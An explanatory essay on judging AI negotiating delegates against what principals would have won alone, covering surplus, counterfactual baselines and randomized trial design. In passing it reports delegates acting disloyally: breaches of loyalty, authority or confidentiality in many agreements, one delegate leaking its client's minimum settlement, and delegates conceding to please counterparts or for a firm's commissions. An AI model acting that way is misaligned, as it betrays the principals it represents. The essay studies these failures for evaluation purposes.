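# Judging AI negotiating delegates by what the principal would have won alone

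## What it means to beat the principal acting alone

An AI negotiating delegate is a computer system, now usually built on a large language model, that bargains for a person or company and can make and accept offers in their name. The person or company is the principal, and the other party, human or AI, is the counterpart. Delegates already buy supplies, sell second-hand goods and trade personal belongings. One way to judge a delegate is to compare its result with the unaided result, which is what the principal would have obtained without it. The rule that a delegate must do at least that well is the unaided floor. Whether a delegate that meets this standard is also faithful to its principal is a separate and harder question.

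Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in which employees of the AI company traded real possessions through copies of its model Claude, followed the usual order of events. Each participant first told Claude in an interview what to trade, at what asking price and in what style. The organisers turned the answers into instructions for a personal agent. The agents then posted listings, exchanged offers and closed deals, and the owners met only to hand over the goods. In *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand market, each delegate receives blunt orders to maximise its principal's "legitimate marketplace surplus", keep the principal's price ceiling secret and walk away from weak deals.

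*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a delegate, which acts without waiting for approval, from an advisor, which proposes a move and lets the human decide, and a coach, which comments on a move the human has drafted.

Companies mostly use delegates to negotiate with their suppliers. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already settle supplier deals this way at scale. Walmart's agents come from Pactum, which says it has more than 50 large companies as customers and reports over 2,500 autonomous negotiations at one of them, Honeywell. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) says Walmart uses the agents for "tail-spend" contracts, the many small purchases spread over thousands of suppliers, and notes that automation can reach suppliers a firm could not afford to bargain with individually.

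Thousands of individual sellers on Xianyu, a large Chinese flea-market platform, have tried the delegate that Kong, Yan and colleagues built at Alibaba and describe in *FishBargain* (2025). Its first module extracts the buyer's price from the chat, including indirect offers such as a request for 20% off. A planner then picks a move, such as a counteroffer or a refusal, taking into account what the buyer may do next. A generator sets a price based on the buyer's latest offer and the seller's bottom price, and writes the reply. American car buyers can pay $40 for a month of a similar service from CarEdge, whose agents haggle with dealers by email and text. This is not quite full delegation, because the customer takes over once satisfied with the terms, according to GOBankingRates' *Here's How To Use AI To Save You Thousands*.

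### Reservation price, bargaining range and surplus

Suppose Ana wants a particular used car and would pay up to $12,000 for it. That figure is her reservation price, the worst price she would accept before walking away. The seller's reservation price is $10,000. Any price between the two leaves both of them better off than no sale, and negotiation theorists call these prices the bargaining range, or the zone of possible agreement. Here the range is $2,000 wide, though Ana and the seller each know only their own reservation price.

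A party's surplus is how much better the agreed price is for that party than its reservation price. It is zero if there is no deal, and it can be negative. At $12,300, for example, Ana would be $300 worse off than if she had walked away.

Bargaining alone, Ana would pay $11,400. Her delegate pays $11,200.

| | Price | Ana's surplus | Seller's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | $11,400 | $600 | $1,400 |
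| Ana's delegate | $11,200 | $800 | $1,200 |
| Best price for Ana | $10,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| No deal | none | $0 | $0 |

The delegate beats the floor by $200. The seller still keeps $1,200 that Ana could in principle have had, since the seller would have accepted as little as $10,000. The $200 comes out of the seller's surplus, because the two surpluses always add up to $2,000 when price is the only issue and the sale goes through.

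### Two results, of which one stays unseen

In statisticians' notation, each person has two potential results, Y(1) with the delegate and Y(0) without it. Measured in surplus, Ana's Y(1) is $800 and her Y(0) is $600, so the delegate's effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0), or $200. The delegate passes if Y(1) is at least as large as Y(0).

We know both prices only because Ana's case is invented. A real buyer buys the car once, so we would see either the delegate's price of $11,200 or the price she reached herself, but not both. Having them negotiate one after the other does not help much, because after an afternoon with Ana the seller knows how badly she wants the car, and a delegate that arrives the next morning faces a different negotiation. Using another car of the same model for the comparison would mean a different seller. Ana could estimate what she would have paid, but she would be guessing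 after hearing the delegate's price.

So no one can check the floor directly for a single person. Evaluators can instead offer the delegate to some people, withhold it from others, and estimate the average difference between the two groups. They also have to define "without the delegate", since Ana might haggle by herself, bring a friend who knows cars, or pay the asking price.

A saving measured from the dealer's first quote doesn't show whether the buyer did better than Y(0). Smith (2025), in *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle*, reports a CarEdge example in which the agent brought a Toyota RAV4 down from a quote of $37,356 to $35,600, a saving of nearly $1,800. A buyer who would have paid the quote gained all of that, less the fee. One who would have haggled down to $35,400 alone lost $200 by using the service, though the advertised saving is the same.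 Kong and colleagues instead compared their full system, which closed deals in 69% of test dialogues, with a version without the added modules, which closed 55%. This is good evidence that the modules work, but it doesn't show what the sellers would have managed by themselves.

### Why the floor appeals when wishes are vague

The main alternative to the floor is to score the delegate against the best possible deal. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a set of simulated negotiations over calendars and purchases, uses such a score, called outcome optimality. It is 1 when the delegate captures the whole bargaining range for its principal and 0 when the counterpart captures it all. Ana's delegate would score 0.4, and Ana alone would score 0.3. *SocialReasoning-Bench* can calculate the score because it sets both sides' reservation prices.

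Liang and Xu instead use a theoretical standard, a Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium, which is a set of strategies and beliefs in which neither side could expect to gain by changing its own strategy and each side updates its beliefs sensibly from what the other does. Computing one requires the payoff formulas, the odds of high or low demand and each side's cost of delay, which their simulated supply-chain negotiation fixes in advance. They see the central question as whether delegates advance their principals' economic interests, rather than whether they bargain like humans. An evaluator who adopts the floor brings back a human benchmark, namely the principal.

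Outside a simulation, the seller's $10,000 limit is secret. The principal's own limit may be hardly clearer, because many people would tell a delegate only to get "a decent price." Microsoft Research concedes that outcome optimality suits settings with clear boundaries, and that some tasks, such as drafting a sensitive message, may have no well-defined bargaining range.

The floor asks for much less. In Ana's case the comparison is

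(12,000 − 11,200) − (12,000 − 11,400) = 11,400 − 11,200 = 200.

Ana's reservation price cancels when the two outcomes are compared, and the seller's never appears. An evaluator who doesn't know what the car is worth to Ana, or how low the seller would go, can still tell that the delegate's $11,200 beats the $11,400 she would have paid alone. The evaluator still has to estimate the $11,400, but other people's negotiations without delegates provide some information about it, and more than they provide about the lowest price a seller would have taken.

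This simplification has limits. The first is that the reservation price no longer cancels out when only one of the two negotiations ends in a deal. Suppose Ana would have failed to buy the car on her own, and the delegate buys it for $11,900. If her reservation price is $12,000, she is $100 better off, but if it is $11,700, she is $200 worse off. This case is common on flea markets, where, as Kong and colleagues point out, sellers often lose a sale because they are offline when the buyer writes. A delegate that closes more sales helps those sellers only if the prices exceed what the goods were worth to them.

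A deal also includes more than a price. If the $11,200 car comes without a warranty that Ana would have insisted on, someone has to estimate what the warranty is worth to her. Her time has to be valued too. CarEdge's chief executive told Smith that the agent saves users about five hours on average, along with more than $1,000. Suppose a delegate pays $11,500 for Ana's car, $100 more than she would have paid. It fails on price, but if it saves her five hours that she values at $30 each, it passes by $50.

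Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning people their preferences. In their experiment, 243 participants in groups of three traded coloured chips whose private values the researchers had set, so each player's surplus was the gain over the value of their starting chips. The resulting score is objective, but it measures how well people served preferences they were given. It leaves open how to score preferences that the principal has never spelled out. An evaluator who uses the floor does not have to find the best deal, but must still be able to rank any two deals that might turn up.

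### Competence, loyalty and the meaning of a pass

A delegate is competent if it can get good terms, and loyal if it acts only for the principal. Ana's $11,200 could reflect a lack of either. The delegate may have done its best for her but conceded too early. Or the firm that runs it may take a commission from car dealers, and the delegate stopped pushing at a price that suited them. The price and the $200 margin over the floor are the same in both cases, so an evaluator would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as the messages, the delegate's instructions or the firm's contracts.

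Poor terms alone are weak evidence that a delegate was disloyal. Microsoft Research scored the delegates' conduct as well as their results, comparing each step with what a reasonable negotiator would have done. Three of the four models tested in the marketplace bargained diligently in roughly 90% of tasks but still got poor terms, which suggests they lacked competence.

Other cases are harder to classify as either incompetence or divided loyalty. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) traces bad bargaining to openness, agreeableness and eagerness for consensus, which are useful traits in a general assistant. In a negotiation, they lead the delegate to disclose information early and to prefer any agreement to none. Such a delegate gives away the principal's money to keep the counterpart happy, even though nobody has bribed it.

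Definitions of loyalty vary too. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) counts a delegate as disloyal only when it agrees to terms worse than the principal's limit. Following the law of agency, it treats confidentiality and respect for the delegate's authority as separate duties. A delegate that paid $11,999 for Ana's car would be loyal in this narrow sense but could fail badly in the wider one.

With the two qualities apart, there are three ways to read a pass:

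- Passing is enough. A delegate that does at least as well as the principal would have done is faithful.
- Passing is necessary but not enough. A delegate that fails is not faithful, and one that passes may or may not be.
- Passing is neither. Faithful delegates can fail and unfaithful ones can pass.

The argument for treating a pass as enough is that people hire a delegate for its results. If Ana ends up no worse off by her own measure, she has lost nothing that she would otherwise have had. Disloyalty also tends to cost the principal money, so a delegate working for somebody else should have trouble passing when the principal bargains well. The test offers little protection when the principal bargains badly. If Ana would have paid $11,900 on her own, a delegate working for the dealer could have charged her $11,800 and passed.

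Those who think a delegate must beat what the principal would have won alone, but that this is not enough, can cite *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, which warns that strong aggregate outcomes do not guarantee faithful representation. Liu measured a related problem. Across 17 openly downloadable models, 48% of agreements involved at least one breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality, and 29% of the agreements with a breach still gave the principal a positive surplus. The scenarios were synthetic and included no people negotiating unaided, so a positive surplus means only that the terms beat the principal's limit, not that they beat what the principal would have won alone.

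One of Liu's episodes comes closer to the floor. In a billing dispute, the company had offered a $140 credit, and the delegate let slip that its client would settle for $145. The company paid exactly $145, which left the client with no surplus. If she had failed to reach a deal alone, her surplus would also have been zero, so the delegate would have met the floor despite revealing the lowest amount she would accept.

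A faithful delegate can fail the test, so passing is not necessary for faithfulness either. It can fail through bad luck, as when the seller is in a foul mood that day and a delegate that did everything right pays $11,500. It can also fail because of its instructions. Suppose Ana, negotiating alone, would have got her $11,400 by bluffing about a rival offer, but she tells her delegate not to lie. The delegate obeys, pays $11,500, and fails by $100. A defender of the floor can answer that a proper score would count honesty, since a principal who asks for it evidently values it. That answer deals with the instruction but not with the seller's mood. It also makes the test far more demanding, because the evaluator must now know what honesty is worth to Ana in dollars. The floor was attractive when her wishes were vague because it didn't require that sort of knowledge.

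## Choosing what the principal would have done without the delegate

Ana's unaided price has so far been $11,400, which assumes that she would have haggled with the seller by herself. She could instead have paid the $11,800 asking price or gone without the car. She could also have had help, since "unaided" only means without the delegate. If she had shown the seller's messages to a chatbot and haggled with its advice, she would have paid $11,100. With a human buyer's agent, she would have paid $11,000, including the agent's fee.

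| What Ana would have done | Cost | Ana's surplus | Delegate, at $11,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not buy the car | none | $0 | Passes by $800 |
| Pay the asking price | $11,800 | $200 | Passes by $600 |
| Haggle alone | $11,400 | $600 | Passes by $200 |
| Haggle with a chatbot's advice | $11,100 | $900 | Fails by $100 |
| Hire a human buyer's agent | $11,000 | $1,000 | Fails by $200 |

The delegate did exactly the same thing in every row.

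### Who would ask for each comparison

Comparing the delegate with Ana haggling alone shows whether it bargains as well as she does. That would interest a researcher studying bargaining skill, and Ana too if she is used to haggling.

A buyer who never haggles would rather know how much the delegate saves her from the asking price. CarEdge likewise measures its advertised savings from the dealer's quote.

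The comparison with not buying shows whether the deal was worth making at all. Someone who worries that a delegate will make bad purchases would use it. It is the easiest test to pass, since any price below $12,000 passes, and the only one in the table that requires the evaluator to know Ana's reservation price.

A person who already uses a chatbot is instead deciding whether to hand over the authority to accept offers. In some of Zhu and colleagues' chip-trading games, every player had access to an advisor, and in others every player had access to a delegate. The researchers also took two sets of results without AI from an earlier study, so they could compare the delegate both with people on their own and with people taking advice.

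Comparing the delegate with a human agent is most useful to a company deciding whether to replace its buyers with software, or to a customer who can afford a professional. Leaving out the professional's fee would bias the comparison against the delegate.

Medical researchers face a similar choice when they test a drug. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), a control group shows what would have happened to patients without the new treatment, or with another treatment known to work. A drug can work better than a placebo but worse than the standard drug. Which result matters to a patient depends on whether that patient could have had the standard drug.

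### Many people never open a negotiation

Many principals would not have haggled on their own, so haggling alone is not always the right comparison for a delegate that haggles. AARP, the American organisation for older people, cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 6,000 members in which only 22% of mattress buyers had haggled. Of those who did, 60% succeeded, saving a median of $258.

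In five studies with 5,881 Americans, *Beyond Propensity* (Hunsaker, Zhang and Lee, 2025) found that 49.7% of adults were willing to pay something to avoid negotiating. Hunsaker says in HealthDay's *Why many Americans will pay more just to avoid negotiating* that participants on average wanted to save 21% to 36% of an item's price before they considered negotiating worthwhile. Ana's haggling would take $400 off $11,800, or about 3%. Participants were stating their thresholds in a study, and car buyers may be more willing to haggle than most people, but these figures make it unsafe to assume that a typical buyer in Ana's position would have tried.

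Job candidates often accept the first offer too. In *Using Intelligent Agents to Examine Gender in Negotiations*, Johnson, DeVault and colleagues asked 440 American computer science students to imagine that a technology company had offered them a software engineering job. Each student had ten minutes to agree on salary, bonus, stock options and holidays with an automated recruiter, which opened with a low offer. A better package earned more entries in a cash lottery, but 43% of the students never made a counteroffer. Those who took the first offer got $80,000, while those who made at least one counteroffer averaged $92,946.

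The students chose for themselves whether to make a counteroffer, so the gap of nearly $13,000 may not be due to the counteroffer alone. The recruiter was also a program designed to make concessions, which a real employer might refuse. The study still shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. The average salary over both groups was roughly $87,000. A delegate that always secured $88,000 would beat this average and would beat the first offer by $8,000, but it would leave the typical student who haggled worse off by about $5,000.

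People's reasons for not negotiating are sometimes mistaken. Seven studies with 3,338 participants, reported in *But what if I lose the offer*, found that job candidates exaggerate the risk that negotiating will cost them the job. Fairly small changes in the situation also affect whether people try:

- A mentor can make a difference. In *Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women* (2022), 33% of mentored women who found a job had negotiated its terms, compared with 24% of those in the control group.
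- The way the seller states the price matters. Lee and Loschelder, in *Too precise to pursue*, found that people are less likely to open a negotiation over a precise price than over a round one, because a precise price makes the seller look inflexible. Ana might haggle over a car listed at $11,800 and pay in full for one listed at $11,785.

Hiring a professional is rarer still. In *Pushing the Envelope*, Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia (2025) studied job seekers in the American technology industry, who earned an average of $221,347 a year. The researchers told them about a personal coaching service for salary negotiations, priced at $1,250 or $2,450. Only 1.1% bought it at full price, and 2.9% did with a discount of more than 80%. A delegate may do worse than an expert coach would and still get nearly all of these people a better result than they would have got alone.

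### When it pays not to negotiate

If people who avoid negotiating would gain from it, a delegate that always haggles helps them. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2018; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020), Exley, Niederle and Vesterlund used a laboratory experiment to test whether such people would gain.

The researchers divided 292 Stanford students into workers and firms. A short task, such as adding numbers, determined how much each person contributed to the revenue that a worker and a firm would share. In each of ten rounds, the computer paired a worker with a firm and suggested a wage equal to the worker's contribution plus a random adjustment between −$4 and +$2. Some workers could either accept the suggested wage or negotiate by chat for up to three minutes. The others had to negotiate every time. If a negotiation failed, the worker received the suggested wage minus $5,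 and the firm also lost $5.

Workers who could choose whether to negotiate chose well. Women entered 66% of the negotiations open to them and men entered 74%. Women gained over the suggested wage in 74% of the negotiations they entered, and men in 71%. These figures do not show that workers should have negotiated more often.

But the workers who had to negotiate every time made gains no more often than the workers with a choice, and they made many more losses. The share of all rounds that ended in a loss rose from 9% to 33% for women and from 14% to 25% for men. Failed negotiations became no more common, so the extra losses came from workers who agreed to less than the suggested wage, perhaps to avoid the $5 penalty.

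The effect on average earnings was less clear. Among the Stanford women, average earnings fell by $0.44 a round, which was not statistically significant, and among the men they barely changed. Average earnings fell significantly for both when the suggested wage was already at or above the worker's contribution, which is when workers with a choice most often declined to negotiate. In a repeat of the experiment with 398 people in Pittsburgh, women's average earnings fell significantly overall, by $0.52.

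Suppose a delegate haggles in every round of this game for a worker who would have accepted a suggested wage of $17. If she had haggled herself, she would have got $15.50. The delegate gets her $16, which is $0.50 more than she would have got by haggling but $1 less than she would have got by accepting. An evaluator who compares the delegate only with the worker's own haggling will record a pass, because that comparison leaves out her option to accept the suggested wage. Deciding whether to negotiate is part of the delegate's job, so it should be scored on that decision as well as on its haggling.

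Exley and colleagues also found that people often take the decision whether to negotiate away from others. In an online version, they offered outsiders a 50-cent bonus and let them give up half of it to stop a worker from opting out of a negotiation. About 55% paid when the worker was a woman, and about 32% when the worker was a man. Workers in that setting earned less when they could not opt out. A company that builds a delegate to haggle every time makes the same decision for all its users.

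These results depend heavily on the $5 penalty. The researchers point out that if failed negotiations carried no penalty, people would do best to negotiate every time. Buying a used car is close to that case, because Ana can usually still pay the asking price after the seller turns down her offer, unless another buyer takes the car first. Negotiating a job offer is riskier, since the employer may withdraw it or hold a grudge from the start.

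Evidence from real job seekers is more favourable to negotiating. Cullen and colleagues sent some participants a message that encouraged them to negotiate and told them how often others tried and succeeded. The share who negotiated rose from 53.7% to 61.0%, and the share whose pay offer improved rose from 30.3% to 36.8%. This implies that about nine in ten of the extra attempts led to a better offer.

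The two findings are compatible. The message left people free to decide, and it worked mainly on those who had underestimated how common or successful negotiating is. Exley and colleagues had told everyone that they could negotiate and what they would lose if they failed, so there was less ignorance to correct, and they then removed the choice. A delegate that always haggles will help people who avoid negotiating because they are misinformed, but it may hurt those who avoid it because they have judged the situation correctly.

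### Harm and the closest possible world

Philosophers have had a similar argument about what it means to harm someone. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) states the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur. The closest possible world is the one that differs from ours as little as possible apart from the missing event. On this account, using the delegate harmed Ana if she would have been better off without it. The unaided floor then amounts to requiring that the delegate not harm its principal.

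The account also gives a reason to prefer some rows of Ana's table to others. In the closest world without the delegate, Ana has the same seller, budget and habits. If she never haggles, she doesn't haggle in that world either, and she pays $11,800. A world in which she suddenly hires a professional is further from the actual one.

A rival view measures harm against a historical baseline, which is how the person was doing before the event. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a version of this view. For Ana, it gives the same answer as the comparison with not buying. On either baseline, a delegate that paid $11,950 would not have harmed her, even if she could have bought the car herself for $11,400. That is too lenient a test of whether she should have used the delegate.

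Chance complicates the counterfactual account. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that if physical processes are chancy, the standard approach to counterfactuals gives no definite answer to how good or bad any event was for someone. They think the account can avoid this only by ignoring untypical scenarios. Ana's case has a milder form of the problem. Had she haggled alone, she might have paid $11,200 on a good day and $11,700 on a bad one, and perhaps no fact settles which it would have been. An evaluator can use her average price instead, but that doesn't give a definite answer for a single purchase.

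### A second delegate in reserve

Pre-emption causes more trouble. Suppose Ana buys the car through the delegate on her phone, but her bank's delegate would have bought it for her otherwise. Either delegate would pay $11,600, while Ana alone would have paid $11,400. Without the phone's delegate, she would have paid the same price through the bank, so on the counterfactual account the phone's delegate did her no harm and meets the floor exactly. The bank's delegate did nothing, so neither delegate fails the test, even though Ana paid $200 more than she would have with no delegate.

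Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, discuss a classic version in which Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have done so. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, yet Alice surely harmed him. Their solution is to assume that Eve still does nothing, as actually happened, and ask how Bob would have fared if Alice had left him alone. He would have kept his clubs. Likewise, if the evaluator keeps the bank's delegate idle, Ana haggles alone and pays $11,400, so the phone's delegate has done her $200 of direct harm.

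Richens and colleagues don't apply this step everywhere. In another of their cases, Alice shoots Bob painlessly because Eve is about to torture him to death. Holding Eve idle would make Alice's act look terrible, though she acted to prevent something worse, so they count the total effect, including the effect on what Eve does. They conclude that direct and total harm are different quantities, and that an evaluator has to know which one the question is about. Ana could ask whether she should have switched off the delegate on her phone, which would have made no difference, or whether it bargained worse than she would have, which it did, by $200.

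Other philosophers would revise the account itself. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, argues that each situation raises its own question about what is good for a person, and that only some alternatives are relevant to it. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, defends another version of the counterfactual account as a solution. The matter is unsettled, but an evaluator can report both figures without settling it. Pre-emption is more likely with delegates than with golf clubs, since someone who gives up one company's delegate may switch to another's.

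### The default action

Richens and colleagues turn the counterfactual account into a formula. In its simplest form, when both outcomes are known, it is

harm = max(0, U(default) − U(actual)),

where U measures how well off the person is and the default is the action used for comparison. When the default's outcome is uncertain, they average over the possibilities. With surplus as the measure, Ana's delegate did no harm if the default is haggling alone, because $600 − $800 is negative. It did $100 of harm if the default is haggling with a chatbot's advice, and $200 if it is hiring a human agent.

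In Richens and colleagues' formula, the evaluator must choose the default, just as a medical researcher must decide what to compare a treatment with. They offer no general method for choosing it, and they regard this freedom as a strength because people who talk about harm usually have some comparison in mind. For example, when a patient dies untreated, a doctor who should have given the standard treatment did harm because that treatment is the doctor's default, while a passing stranger with no duty of care did no harm because the stranger's default is to give no treatment.

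What a person is owed can therefore affect the default. Ana's delegate did $200 worse than a human agent would have, but if nobody owed her a human agent, it seems odd to say the delegate harmed her by $200. It would seem less odd if her employer had provided a human agent for years and then replaced the agent with software.

One of their examples is close to the case of a negotiating delegate. Alice has put $80 into the stock market and asks an AI assistant to manage the investment. The default is to leave the investment as she made it. If the market falls, the assistant did not cause the loss she would have suffered anyway. Similarly, a seller in a foul mood might also have charged Ana more if she had negotiated herself, so a fair comparison uses the price she would have got from that seller on that day.

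*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) also takes the person working without the system as the default. The system gives an expert a shortlist of possible answers, and it can do harm only in cases the expert would have got right alone.

### A rule for choosing

A workable rule is to compare the delegate with what the principal would really have done without it, and to state that option before anyone sees the results. The comparison follows from the purpose of the floor, which is to ensure that people lose nothing they would otherwise have had. If Ana would never have hired a human agent, she did not lose the price that agent would have negotiated.

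The second half is needed because $11,200 passes three of the five comparisons and fails two. Once the price is known, the delegate's maker can make the delegate look good by choosing the asking price as the comparison, and a rival can make it look bad by choosing the human agent, both using accurate numbers.

Estimating what people would have done requires evidence, such as how they bought their last car or what similar people do without a delegate. Expert opinion is a poor substitute. Cullen and colleagues asked 117 academic experts to predict the results of their experiments, and most expected discounted coaching to increase negotiation rates and pay by more than the encouraging message would, but the message increased both by more.

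Often the evidence will give only probabilities. Suppose half of the buyers like Ana would use a chatbot, 30% would haggle alone and 20% would pay the asking price. Their average price would be

0.5 × 11,100 + 0.3 × 11,400 + 0.2 × 11,800 = 11,330.

The delegate passes by $130 on average, although it does worse than the chatbot would for half of these buyers. This result will also go out of date. If everyone in the group started using a chatbot, the average would drop to $11,100 and the same delegate would fail.

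If the principal would have used another delegate, the rule is to compare the new delegate with that one. An evaluator who also wants to know whether either delegate bargains as well as the principal can add a comparison with the principal bargaining alone, as long as this is also stated in advance. For Ana, the evaluator could state that she would have bargained for the car in her usual way, with a chatbot if she normally uses one, and then bought it or walked away, and that fees count as part of the price.

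## Designing a randomized comparison

People who use a delegate usually differ in other ways from people who don't. Comparing the two groups' results is the quickest way to estimate what a delegate adds, but it mixes the delegate's effect with the effects of those differences. Statisticians call this the selection problem. Research on home sales, where some owners hire a broker and others sell by themselves, shows how large the problem can be.

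### Home sellers with and without a broker

Bernheim and Meer (2008), in *Do Real Estate Brokers Add Value When Listing Services Are Unbundled?*, studied a neighbourhood of about 800 homes on Stanford University's land, where only faculty and some senior staff may buy. Nearly every seller uses the university's free listing service, with or without a broker, so any effect of hiring a broker there comes from the broker's advice, marketing and negotiating, not the listing. The records covered 755 sales between 1980 and early 2008, 133 of them through brokers.

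| What the comparison takes into account | Price with a broker, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Year of sale | 43% higher |
| Also size, age, neighbourhood and other recorded features | About the same |
| Also anything else about a home that stays constant | 5.9% lower |
| Also different price trends for different kinds of home | 7.5% lower |

The 43% gap arose because brokers sold the larger and more valuable homes, which earn them larger commissions. The gap vanished once Bernheim and Meer controlled for the home features in the records. They then compared sales of the same home at different dates, which removes the effect of views, architecture and other lasting qualities missing from the records. In that comparison, brokers seemed to lower the price. The estimated reduction of 5.9% narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, and the 7.5% estimate meets it.

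An earlier version of the study, *How Much do Real Estate Brokers Add?* (2007), found no evidence that brokers changed the average selling price, but found that they sold homes faster. Research on one small market has therefore found a large benefit, no effect and a substantial loss, depending on what the analyst adjusts for.

Even the last row of the table may be wrong, because sellers differ as well as homes. An owner who is short of money might both hire a broker and accept a low offer, which would make the broker look responsible for the low price. Bernheim and Meer had too few repeat sellers to adjust for this directly, so they looked for households that did unusually well or badly in more than one transaction. They found no such pattern, which is reassuring, but each comparison used fewer than 150 pairs of sales.

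Hendel, Nevo and Ortalo-Magné (2009) followed homes and households over seven years in a larger dataset and, by Bernheim and Meer's account, found that brokers had no effect on price. But they compared homes that brokers had listed in their shared database with homes that owners had advertised on a website, so sellers who used brokers got the database as well. If the database raises prices, brokers' other services could lower them by as much, leaving no overall difference. An evaluator would face the same problem with a delegate that comes with access to a marketplace.

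Bernheim and Meer cite Levitt and Syverson's finding that real estate agents sell their own homes for nearly 4% more than comparable homes and take about nine days longer to sell them. That suggests agents serve clients less well than they serve themselves. It doesn't show whether the clients would have done better alone, because an agent who makes less effort for a client may still outperform an amateur.

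People who use AI delegates will differ from those who don't, and it is hard to guess in which direction. Confident hagglers may decline a delegate, which would make delegates look worse than they are, while careful shoppers may be the first to try one, which would make delegates look better. If a random draw decides who can have a delegate, both groups will contain about the same share of confident hagglers and careful shoppers.

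### Setting up the trial

Suppose an evaluator recruits 1,000 people who are about to buy a used car. The evaluator first writes down the alternative and the outcome. As in Ana's case, the alternative is that each buyer bargains in their usual way. The outcome could be the buyer's surplus 30 days later, after fees. To calculate it, the evaluator asks all the buyers for their reservation prices before randomly choosing who gets the delegate, so that the assignment cannot affect their answers.

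The draw then splits the buyers into two groups, called arms, with 500 given access to the delegate and 500 left without it. The evaluator randomizes access rather than use because people can't reasonably be forced to let a machine spend their money. Zhu and colleagues took this approach in their chip-trading games, where players could decide on every turn whether to use the AI. Each player tried the advisor, the coach and the delegate in random order, so practice did not favour any of them. Their comparison with the earlier study of people playing without AI is weaker, because no random draw decided who took part in which study. A test of the floor therefore needs to assign its unaided arm in the same draw as the arm with access.

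How counterparts are assigned matters as much as how principals are. If the delegates happen to meet softer sellers than the unaided buyers do, they will look better than they are. The evaluator can assign sellers at random too, or rotate them so that each one meets as many delegates as unaided buyers. With rotation, however, a seller who has just faced a hard bargainer may treat the next buyer differently. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) point out in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* that people shift their behaviour in response to the other side, fatigue and emotion, while an AI counterpart can begin every negotiation in the same state.

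AI counterparts make a cleaner comparison, but its results may not carry over to human sellers. Vaccaro and Curhan say the evidence is mixed on how closely negotiations between AIs resemble those involving people. They suggest running many AI-only negotiations and using smaller samples with people to correct the results.

The evaluator must also decide whether to tell the sellers that they are dealing with an AI. Zhu and colleagues kept this from the other players. Hiding it shows how well the delegate bargains when sellers don't treat it differently for being an AI. But if sellers will know in ordinary use, their reaction will affect what the principal gets, so the evaluator should tell them in the trial too. An evaluator who wants to measure both can randomize a second time, among the sellers facing a delegate, to choose which ones are told.

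The evaluator analyses everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to. A buyer who had access to the delegate but ignored it still counts in the access arm, and a buyer in the other arm who found a similar delegate elsewhere still counts in that arm. Moving or dropping these buyers would bring back the selection problem, because they chose for themselves whether to use a delegate.

### Failed negotiations, fees and time

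Dropping failed negotiations does similar damage. Suppose that each arm attempts 100 negotiations.

| | Delegate | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| Deals closed | 60 | 90 |
| Average surplus per closed deal | $900 | $700 |
| Total surplus | $54,000 | $63,000 |
| Average surplus per attempt | $540 | $630 |

The delegate looks $200 better per closed deal but is $90 worse per attempt. The per-attempt figure is the relevant one because the principal has to decide whether to use the delegate before knowing whether a deal will follow.

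Zero accurately values a failed negotiation, because the reservation price already reflects what else the buyer could do with the money. Leaving failures out would compare the delegate's 60 successes with the other arm's 90, and those are no longer similar negotiations. The delegate may have closed only the easy ones. It could also raise its average gain per closed deal without bargaining better, by refusing every deal that offered a small gain.

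Some failed negotiations leave the principal with a loss, not just a missed gain. In the wage experiment by Exley, Niederle and Vesterlund, a failed negotiation should count as −$5 relative to the suggested wage. In other cases, the principal still buys after the negotiation fails. If Ana haggles without success and then pays the $11,800 asking price, the result should be recorded as her surplus of $200.

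Errors in the reservation prices don't cancel out when one arm closes more deals than the other. Suppose buyers negotiating alone close 90 deals in 100 attempts and the delegate closes 60 in 100. If every buyer overstates their reservation price by $100, the error adds $90 per attempt to the buyers' average gain and $60 to the delegate's, so the delegate looks $30 worse per attempt than it is. An evaluator can repeat the calculation with lower reservation prices to see whether the conclusion changes.

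Fees and time belong in the same sum. Suppose that the delegate costs $40 whether or not it gets a deal, and saves the principal five hours. At $30 an hour, its result per attempt is

540 − 40 + (5 × 30) = 650,

which beats the $630 that people win alone. At $20 an hour it comes to $600, and the delegate fails. Because the value of an hour can decide the result, the evaluator should set it before the trial and also report the result in money alone.

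The software's speed can also affect the comparison. In Zhu and colleagues' games, the AI model took an average of 10.55 seconds to respond, or 18.3% of the time players had for each decision. This left players with an advisor or coach less time to review its suggestions and write their offers, while a delegate made the move itself. A trial with a tight time limit may therefore favour delegates over advisors in a way that a week of emails with a car dealer would not.

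### The effect of access and the effect of use

The access effect is the average result for everyone given access to the delegate, whether or not they used it, minus the average for everyone not given access. Medical researchers call this the intention-to-treat effect. If the 500 buyers with access average $700 in surplus and the 500 without it average $600, the access effect is $100.

Suppose that 60% of the buyers with access use the delegate, and that 10% of the others find a similar one elsewhere. The $100 then understates what the delegate does for those who use it, because many buyers with access ignored it and some without access had one anyway. The use effect corrects for this:

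use effect = access effect ÷ (share using a delegate with access − share using one without access)

Here it is 100 ÷ (0.6 − 0.1), or $200.

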